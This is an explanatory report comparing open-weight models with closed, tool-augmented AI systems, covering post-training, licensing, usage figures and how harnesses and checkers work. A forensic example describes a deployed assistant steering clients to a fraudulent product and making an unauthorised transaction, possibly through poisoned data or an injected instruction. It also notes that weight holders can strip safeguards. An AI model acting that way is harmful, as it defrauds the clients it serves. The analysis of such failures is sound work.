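# Why AI developers sell closed, tool-augmented systems instead of releasing open models

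## Base models, open weights, wrappers and hosted systems

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Some developers release open models by publishing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and alter the model. Others keep their models closed by holding the weights on their own servers and selling access to a hosted system, which consists of the model and the software around it. Customers can reach a hosted system only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. The strongest models of late 2026 are mostly hosted. On 1 September, closed models held the top four places in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general capability, and open models held the next four, according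 to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### From raw training to a product

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient model to follow, because the company sold it at several stages of finish.

Developers first train a model on raw text, which produces a base model. They gather petabytes of text and keep only a fraction. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of 2026 teaching slides, puts the amount collected and filtered at 10 to 20 times the amount used. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across all the training text.

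A base model treats a question as a document to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how GPT-3 responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced a list of similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. The list is useless as an answer, but it is a sensible prediction, since the prompt could easily come from a worksheet or a list of essay titles. OpenAI gave the same prompt to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, and got an explanation that began with people going to the moon.

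This further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, split it into two steps. The developer first trains the base model on many examples of human exchanges to produce an "instruct" model, then adds examples of helpful replies and refusals to produce a "chat" model. They warn that developers use the two labels loosely and often merge the steps.

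Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo models, gives a second example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He gave two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed the sentence and continued with calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training the same model, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. In this example, post-training mostly changed the form of the reply.

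Researchers want base models partly because adapting one is much cheaper than training one. Turning a base model into a chat model takes far less computing power than training the base model did, and typically only a few million example instructions. As Blankvoort and Dingemanse point out, many more groups can therefore afford it. Base models also help researchers trace a chat model's faults. If an assistant gives biased answers about some group of people, researchers can run the same test on its base model to help tell whether the bias came from the raw text or from post-training, which is hard to tell from the finished assistant alone.

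Base models are less raw than they used to be, because developers now add curated material late in the first training stage. An open-weight release also does not always include the base model. For example, the European index, as updated in August 2026, lists the base model behind OpenAI's GPT OSS as "unspecified".

After post-training, the developer still has only a set of weights and some code to run them. The wrapper turns these into a product. It can include standing instructions to the model, a chat window, content filters, identity checks and usage monitoring. Protections outside the weights are called system-level safeguards. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) noted that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove these safeguards. GPT-3's first wrapper was simple: in 2020 OpenAI offered an API that took text in and returned text, along with a process for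 approving customers. In late 2022 OpenAI put a chat interface around GPT-3.5, a later model in the series, and released it as ChatGPT, which gained about a million users in five days, according to Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*. Other companies also write wrappers when they build apps on a developer's API.

A wrapper that connects a model to search, code execution or files turns it into a tool-augmented system, which some research papers call a "compound AI system". The harness is the part of the wrapper that runs the model in a loop, manages its memory and passes on its tool calls. In a hybrid system, one of the connected components is a conventional program that does part of the reasoning or checking. For example, a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant checks it line by line.

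### Two distinctions that the debate often merges

People who argue about "open" and "closed" AI often have two contrasts in mind: who holds the weights, and what surrounds the model when somebody uses it. The two vary independently, and all four combinations exist.

| | Bare model | Tool-augmented system |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | The base version of Ai2's Olmo 3 32B, downloaded and run on the user's own machine | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, run inside an open-source harness such as OpenHands |
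| **Closed weights** | Anthropic's Claude, called through its API with no tools attached | OpenAI's ChatGPT, with search and code execution |

A closed model used without tools may not be a bare model, because the customer cannot remove any filters or routing that the provider applies on its own servers. Mozilla notes that two of the leading closed models in its comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are "scored as deployed systems with fallbacks", meaning that a second model takes over when the first does not answer. Their scores therefore apply to the whole system.

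On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which the model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and the closed Sol scored 88.8. Each score measures a model and a harness together, so the half-point gap could come from either, and the scores alone don't show that open weights have nearly caught up with closed ones on this kind of work. Mozilla also describes the results in this part of its report as mostly vendor-run.

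A developer can also release a model's weights and sell a hosted product. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as downloadable weights, an API and a consumer app at the same time. The app and the API refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, and Scott Logic traces the refusals partly to the model's own training. Perplexity, an American search company, downloaded the weights and reduced the refusals by training the model further, which no outside company could have done with a closed model.

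### Open weights and open source

Rebuilding a model takes more than its weights, so the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in its Open Source AI Definition. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

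The data clause is a compromise. A developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe all the training data, including its origin, selection, labelling and filtering, and list whatever is public or available from third parties. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* hold that a model is open source only if the data is public too. The OSI replies that different laws govern different kinds of data and that full publication is often impossible. Both points seem right to some degree. A description may be enough to build something similar, but nobody can search a description to check whether the training set contained the answers to a particular benchmark.

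In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the data requirement in the OSI's AI definition and found that none supplied the data recipe. Beside the result, Mozilla prints the OSI's ten older criteria for ordinary software, which do not mention training data. The finding covers prominent releases, and some open-source models do exist. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several developers that publish weights, data and code, including Ai2 with Olmo, EleutherAI with Pythia and Hugging Face with SmolLM. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for doing the same.

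Nvidia's Nemotron models are a borderline case. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, counts them as true open source, whereas Lambert places them partway along a spectrum because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. Under the OSI's rule, their status would depend on why Nvidia withheld the rest of the data and how fully it described what it withheld.

A model's licence gives users legal permission to modify what they have received, which may be only the weights. DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million selling access to the model. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not mean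 they meet the organisation's AI definition.

### Three levels of access

An outsider's access to a system determines what they can find out about it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines three levels of access. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access adds the records of the deployment: logs, the prompts in force, retrieved documents and tool-call traces. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the training configuration.

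In one worked example, a financial advice firm deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a malicious instruction hidden in some input, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm has grey-box access, so it can go through its logs and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider has white-box access and can test whether the training data was the cause. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs. It must infer the cause by probing the system or building a stand-in for it, and is much less confident in its conclusion.

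Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the levels idealised, and open-weight models don't fit them exactly. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 and runs it in their own harness has the weights and every log, which is more than grey-box access, but lacks the training data needed for white-box access. Only a release that also included the training data would give an outsider access close to the developer's.

### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

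OpenAI first publicly decided to withhold a language model in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, because people might use the model to impersonate others or to produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work.

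OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and watched for abuse. It published a 345-million-parameter version in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then it had commissioned research on the risks. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next size down, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this was limited reassurance because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. Oren Etzioni, then head of Ai2, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

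OpenAI launched its API in June 2020 and did not publish GPT-3's weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations other than big companies could have used the weights. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by cutting off customers, whereas it could not recall a published model.

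Running costs are the weakest of these reasons for keeping the weights secret. They explain why a small business would want someone else to host the model, but a developer can offer hosting and also publish the weights, as DeepSeek later did. When OpenAI revisited the decision in its 2024 submission, it quoted its arguments about revenue and misuse but not the one about running costs.

Meta took a middle course in February 2023. Its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced four foundation models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, available under a noncommercial licence to researchers approved case by case. Meta argued that restricted access to large models was holding back efforts to understand them and to reduce bias, toxicity and misinformation. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Vice described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary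 AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would keep sharing its models with researchers.

The episode showed how much outsiders could do with a capable foundation model. Groups at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere soon built chat models on LLaMA, including Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained it on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, an early case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that allowed commercial use, but companies with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask for permission. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss that August.

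## How far closed systems have displaced open models

The claim that closed systems are replacing open models could mean that open models have fallen too far behind to be useful, that people use them less, that companies try them and then deploy something else, or that developers have stopped publishing them. One can be true without the others. For example, open models could be a year behind the frontier and still handle most of the world's AI traffic, if most of that traffic is easy work. Nearly all the published figures are for open-weight models and don't separate out the few that are fully open source.

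### Capability

A widely cited estimate of the gap comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch takes the score of the best open-weight model and works out how long ago a closed model first reached it. This lag was about three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026 it averaged four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So someone willing to wait four months can, on average, download roughly what closed developers sell today. The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

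Mozilla compared open and closed models on 1 September 2026. The best open model was three points behind the leader on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and five points behind on the ECI, where the average gap is eight. The timing favored open models, because the gap shrinks when somebody releases a strong open model and grows again with the next closed release. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 that same day and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached one large group of developers two days later. Mozilla's comparison used the older Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

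Mozilla also estimated the lag, at 4.4 months, from data published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task (in human working time) a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's fit, closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models do. If a closed model manages 12 hours, its open counterpart manages about seven. Open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months in the same fit, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. However, Mozilla calls its analysis a simplified reproduction, which is weak support for that projection.

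The gap between closed and open models also depends on the task. Kimi K3 entered a public ranking for building websites in first place. On a test of professional knowledge work graded by experts, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Two other models differed much more clearly on a test of finding several scattered facts in a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

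Few people can run the largest open models on their own hardware, and for everyone else the gap is wider. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. A small company can rent a larger open model from a hosting company, but if it wants to keep its data on its own machines, it gives up much more than three points.

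By November the gap looked much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 47. This 18-point gap can't be compared directly with September's three-point gap, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one for how often a model makes things up. Scoring September's models on the new version of the index would show how much the gap really changed.

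The article's other figure, a lag of "up to nine months", is weaker evidence. It is an unattributed projection of what could happen if US chip controls and closed developers' defences against distillation slow the Chinese labs down. The article also treats the six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity as a lag in intelligence generally. Open models probably lost ground that autumn, because closed developers had released several stronger models, but these figures don't show how much.

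The longer record suggests that open models have not steadily lost ground to closed ones. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports figures from Mozilla's July edition, which used a different measure from the September one. Closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, half a point that August and almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. The lead then grew to 3.3 points as closed developers improved their reasoning models. All these comparisons leave out anything closed developers have built but not yet released, so they understate those developers' internal lead.

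### Usage

Open models' share of use has grown quickly on the services that publish figures. One of these is OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. Mozilla cites its rankings for August 2026, in which open-weight models held eight of the top ten places by token volume. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight models.

Token counts can exaggerate a model's popularity. A coding agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a person asking a question. Agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on how companies buy AI. The number of requests is a useful second measure. In June, open models led OpenRouter on tokens but not on requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek took the lead on requests too, replacing Google, which had held it for 51 weeks.

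Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway. Open-weight models accounted for 7% of its tokens in December 2025, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (Vercel, 2026) gives the company's own figures for June 2026. For OpenRouter, *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Marchandon) cites a calculation by the consultancy Capgemini. In every case, open-weight models had a far larger share of usage than of spending.

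| Where and when | Share of usage | Share of spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's gateway, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72% | 27% | Marchandon |
| US enterprises, September 2026 | 19% | 4% | Menlo Ventures |

Lower prices can fully explain why open models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, gives the average prices in Menlo's report as about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Suppose companies use 100 million tokens, 19 million of them on open models. The open models cost 19 × $0.13, or $2.47, and the closed ones cost 81 × $0.70, or $56.70. Open models then make up about 4% of the bill, the share Menlo reported. The 4% is therefore not separate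 evidence that companies avoid open models.

Vercel and OpenRouter record only the traffic that developers send through them, so they miss everyone who uses ChatGPT or another consumer app and every company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. These omissions make open models look more popular than they are. The services also miss companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, which makes open models look less popular, but this group is probably smaller. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which US models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026. That figure sorts models by country rather than openness, but the leading American assistants run on closed models.

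### The reported fall in enterprise use

In 2026 some commentators wrote that large companies were turning away from open models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion article, said that enterprise use had "reportedly fallen" but named no source. The claim probably comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys companies' AI buyers. Menlo Ventures (2025) put open models at 13% of AI workloads in July 2025, down from 19% six months earlier. Its December report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 11%.

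Menlo discloses in its reports that it has invested in Anthropic, whose business depends on closed models. It has also invested in OpenRouter, which routes requests to both open and closed models. The Anthropic investment gives Menlo a reason to welcome evidence that companies prefer closed models, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

Menlo changed its method between its July and December figures. For July, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies and reported shares of usage. For December, it surveyed 495 decision-makers at US enterprises and converted their usage into approximate dollars. It also weighted the answers by each company's scale, so a few large customers could have moved the result. The drop from 19% to 11% may be real, but the figures do not measure quite the same thing.

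Menlo attributed the drop mostly to Llama, then the most widely used open model in large companies. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Meta released no major successor that year. Most of the stronger alternatives were Chinese, and companies were wary of Chinese models. Menlo also said that open models trailed closed ones by nine to twelve months, while Epoch AI measured a gap of three months that autumn. Buyers may have judged models by their own tasks rather than by benchmarks. One respondent tried Llama and DeepSeek, then moved everything to closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up with the performance of closed-source over time".

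The decline then reversed in Menlo's own figures. In September 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 400 US decision-makers for Menlo, and open models' share of usage was back at 19%. Over the preceding year, companies' token usage had grown 22.5-fold for open models and 12.1-fold for closed ones. Menlo's stake in Anthropic gives it no reason to exaggerate this recovery, though its stake in OpenRouter might give it one.

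The recovery did not extend to Llama. In late 2025, Chinese models made up about a tenth of companies' use of open models. 观察者网 reports that by September 2026 they accounted for 89% of US companies' spending on open models, with Kimi at 61% and Llama at 7%. The first figure measures usage and the second measures spending, but that can't explain so large an increase. Companies had apparently lost interest in Llama specifically, and many later adopted Chinese open models.

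Evidence from other sources mostly fits growth from a low base:

- Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies, saw open-weight models' share of tokens rise from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, a brief second-hand account.
- Ramp, a company that handles business payments, looked at customers that spend money on AI. The share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, as reported in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).
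- Capgemini surveyed 500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year, and half would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the cost.

An earlier survey, by contrast, found a growing preference for closed models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at large companies, and more than a third preferred closed models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The executives mentioned data security, faster improvement and a shortage of in-house AI staff. The rest may have used both kinds, and 81% of the companies already used three or more model families.

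Closed developers also gained. Menlo Ventures calculates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of what companies spent on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from finished products such as the labs' own coding agents, whose revenue rose from $1 billion to $24 billion.

Some closed products contain open models. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI programming tool, builds on a Chinese open-weight model, and Tully and colleagues note that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-facing AI features. Customers of both companies use a hosted system without handling the model's weights. This seriously complicates the claim that closed systems are replacing open models, because growth in such products increases the use of both.

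### From trial to production

SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half of all respondents using both. However, 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models.

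The 12-point difference is between two overlapping groups of different sizes. Of all the developers surveyed, about 40% used open models in production (51% of the 79% who used open models) and about 45% used closed models in production (63% of the 71% who used closed models), so closed models lead by about five points. The survey does not measure how much each model is used, so a developer with one small application counts as much as one whose product serves millions of people.

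Production use of closed models varies with company size much more than production use of open models. Among professional developers who used closed models, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises had them in production. Among those who used open models, the share ranged only from 53% to 57%. These are percentages of developers already using each kind of model, though Business Standard presented the 73% and 57% as the shares of large enterprises that had adopted each kind.

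Mozilla and SlashData attribute developers' difficulties with open models to the work of running them rather than to their quality. In their survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a difficulty, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% deployment and scaling. Only 17% said performance was not good enough. That last figure may be too low, because developers who found open models too weak may have stopped using them and so been left out of the group. Mozilla partly addresses this by comparing developers who still used open models with those who had stopped. Those who had stopped mentioned operational problems more often, while the two groups mentioned cost and compliance at similar rates.

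SlashData concludes from the flat line across company sizes that individual organisations cannot solve the problem with money and staff, since large enterprises have both. But large enterprises may also choose closed models because suppliers include things that their legal and security departments require. Mozilla lists several that closed developers package by default, such as compliance with US health-privacy law and an option for the supplier to retain no data. If so, better deployment software would help open models less than SlashData expects.

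### What developers publish

Developers are still publishing model weights, some for the first time. In December 2026, Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model and Nvidia planned to expand its Nemotron family, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News. The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Alibaba, however, offered Qwen 4 only through an API, even though earlier Qwen models were among the most popular open ones. These releases don't show how good the open models are compared with those the developers kept closed, or whether anyone uses them.

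Meta began sharing Llama's weights in 2023, at first to widen researchers' access. After Llama 4's poor reception in 2025, it formed an expensive new team to build more advanced AI. In April 2026 it introduced a new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

By the summer Meta was campaigning for open weights again. On 24 July it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 other companies in an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a computer with a single graphics card, and promised to publish Muse Spark's weights later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 6,500-word essay that concentrating AI in a few companies was itself a danger.

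The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also appealed to the government. He said that American developers had to comply with restrictions on training data that foreign developers escaped, and that these restrictions would stop American open models from leading. He promised that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

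Meta released an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October, as it had promised, after selling the model as a closed product for about six months. According to CNA, the open version has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. It runs on two high-end Macs.

By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Security is a familiar reason for withholding weights, but it is less clear why performance would be one. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so nobody outside the company can tell how much better it is than the model Meta released openly.

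These decisions are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's suggestion, on a podcast, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. They are better explained by a commercial policy of selling the newest model and publishing its predecessor. Subimal Bhattacharjee, writing for NDTV, points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and undercuts rivals that charge for access. This argument explains Spark and Glimmer better than it explains Wonder. If other developers adopt the same policy, new open models will keep appearing several months behind closed ones because their developers choose the delay.

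A developer may release a model without a base version because that version is already public. Meta published Llama 3.3 in late 2024 without a base model. In the Hugging Face discussion *Will you be releasing the base model?*, the user migtissera asked Meta for it and argued that it mattered far more than the finished version. Participants guessed that there might be nothing new to release, because Meta had not changed the model's knowledge cutoff or the 15 trillion tokens of training data. Meta replied that the base model was "still the same as 3.1", which people could already download.

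Counting releases that lack a base model would therefore exaggerate how much developers hold back. A fair count requires checking whether the developer of each release trained a new base model and withheld it. Among more recent releases, Olmo 3 32B has a public base version and GPT OSS has none on record, but these two cases cannot show whether developers are withdrawing base models.

Closed systems have displaced open models only in a narrow sense. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and now Meta reserve their strongest models for hosted products, and most company spending on AI goes to closed models. But open models are still used for everyday work, and their share of it grew during 2026, including inside products whose customers may not know they are using an open model.

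## How a tool-augmented system works and what it adds to the model

Suppose someone uploads a year of electricity bills to a hosted assistant and asks whether a new tariff would save them money. A model alone is unreliable here because it lacks the tariff's current price and may make mistakes when adding up twelve months of readings. A tool-augmented system can look up the price and run a short program to do the sums. Details vary by provider, but most systems would handle the request in roughly this order.

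### One request, step by step

The app sends the question and the file to the provider's servers, where a router may choose which model handles them. Routing saves money because a small model can answer easy questions. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) describes a router called FrugalGPT, which learns from a few examples which models to try and can match the best single model at up to 90% lower cost. The user sees the product's name and sometimes a model's name, but usually not how the router chose.

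The wrapper then assembles the text the model will read. It typically starts with the provider's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, then adds any earlier conversation and the new question. The model receives this as one sequence of tokens. The user normally sees only their own messages and the replies.

The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Here it would look for the energy company's price page. Some wrappers search automatically, while others let the model write the query. The user often gets links to the sources but rarely sees the exact passages the model read. In early 2024, Databricks found retrieval in 60% of applications built on language models, according to Zaharia and colleagues.

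The model now has the price and the bills, but it can only produce text, so it cannot run a program itself. Instead, it outputs a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies the input, here a few lines of Python. OpenAI (2026) explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it trains its models to write private reasoning before a reply or a tool call. The user may see a summary of that reasoning, or just a label such as "analysing data".

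The harness reads the tool call and runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. In *PRO-LONG*, for example, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their agents in a container that offered Python with only its standard library. Some products let the user open the code and its output, while others show only that a tool ran.

The harness adds the program's output to the conversation and calls the model again. If the program crashed because one bill was missing, the model can write a corrected version for the harness to run. A long task eventually fills the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The harness must then delete old messages or replace them with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. The user generally cannot see what the summary left out.

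Before sending the answer, the system may run tests, use a second model to check whether the sources support it, or apply a content filter. If the answer fails, the system can try again or pass the request to another model. The user then reads that the new tariff would save about £70 a year, perhaps with a link to the price page. They can check the price and redo the sum, but cannot tell from the answer how many attempts it took or which model wrote it.

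### The argument for systems over models

Zaharia and colleagues argued on the Berkeley AI research blog in February 2024 that developers would increasingly get the best results from systems like this rather than from a model alone. They called them compound AI systems, a term that also covers software that only calls one model several times.

Their main reason is that engineering can improve some results more cheaply than training can. They imagine a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling the training budget might raise this to 35%, but software that draws many answers from the same model and tests each one might raise it to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but Google's AlphaCode 2 worked this way. It generated up to a million programs per problem, filtered and scored them, and performed at the 85th percentile of human contestants.

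A trained model's knowledge is fixed, so a developer who wants current information has to add search. A company may also want an assistant to answer each employee using only the files that employee is allowed to open. This is hard to arrange if the model has learned from all the files, but a tool-augmented system can check permissions before it retrieves anything.

The remaining reasons to build a system are control and cost. Training cannot guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of output, but a developer can filter outputs or attach citations to them. A developer can also decide how much to spend on each answer. Code suggestions that appear as a programmer types have to be cheap and fast, so GitHub Copilot used small models with search rules around them. A client might pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion, and the developer could spend that money on extra attempts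 and checks.

The article promotes its authors' own tool, DSPy, and some of them had colleagues at Databricks, which sells software for building such systems. They also picked their examples. Still, one example directly measures what a system adds. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% after seeing five worked examples. When Google instead sampled 32 reasoned answers per question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed, the score rose to 90.04%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five examples, so whether Gemini was ahead depended on which score Google reported.

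### A model paired with a symbolic solver

AlphaGeometry solves olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a symbolic engine, a conventional program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed logical rules. The engine is dependable but can get stuck, because many geometry proofs need an extra point or line that the problem does not mention. The language model suggests one, and the engine starts deriving again.

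A school exercise shows the division of labour between the model and the engine. The task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal.

A bad suggestion from AlphaGeometry's model wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the engine derives every step. On a timed test, the system performed at a level between silver and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geometry suits this design unusually well because its rules are complete enough for a program to apply. No comparable engine can confirm that a legal opinion or a market forecast is correct.

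### The arithmetic of sampling and checking

When a checker never makes mistakes, extra attempts can only raise the system's success rate. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, five tries raise the success rate from 30% to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, without any further training.

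Real tries are rarely independent in this way. A model with an average success rate of 30% may solve half the problems 60% of the time and never solve the other half. In five tries, it would find a correct answer for 99% of the solvable problems, so overall coverage would be 49%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same pattern in data from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. The simple formula predicts 96% coverage after ten tries, but the measured success rates for individual problems gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

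An imperfect checker lowers the figure again. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A single try produces an accepted, correct answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, and fails when it accepts none, Iyengar shows that its chance of success after k tries is:

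(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer in k tries, which approaches 1 as k grows. Because the first factor does not depend on k, more tries cannot raise the system's success rate above this share. The table applies the formula to the model with a 30% average success rate, using a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

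| | Success after five tries | Limit with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, perfect checker | 83% | 100% |
| Independent tries, imperfect checker | 69% | 79% |
| Half the problems unsolvable, perfect checker | 49% | 50% |
| Half the problems unsolvable, imperfect checker | 46% | 47% |

In the last row, the model can never solve the problem, so every accepted answer is wrong. The system has a 41% chance of submitting a wrong answer after five tries and an 88% chance after twenty. Extra computing therefore makes the system more likely to submit a wrong answer that has passed a check instead of reporting that it found no answer, which is worse for someone who trusts the check.

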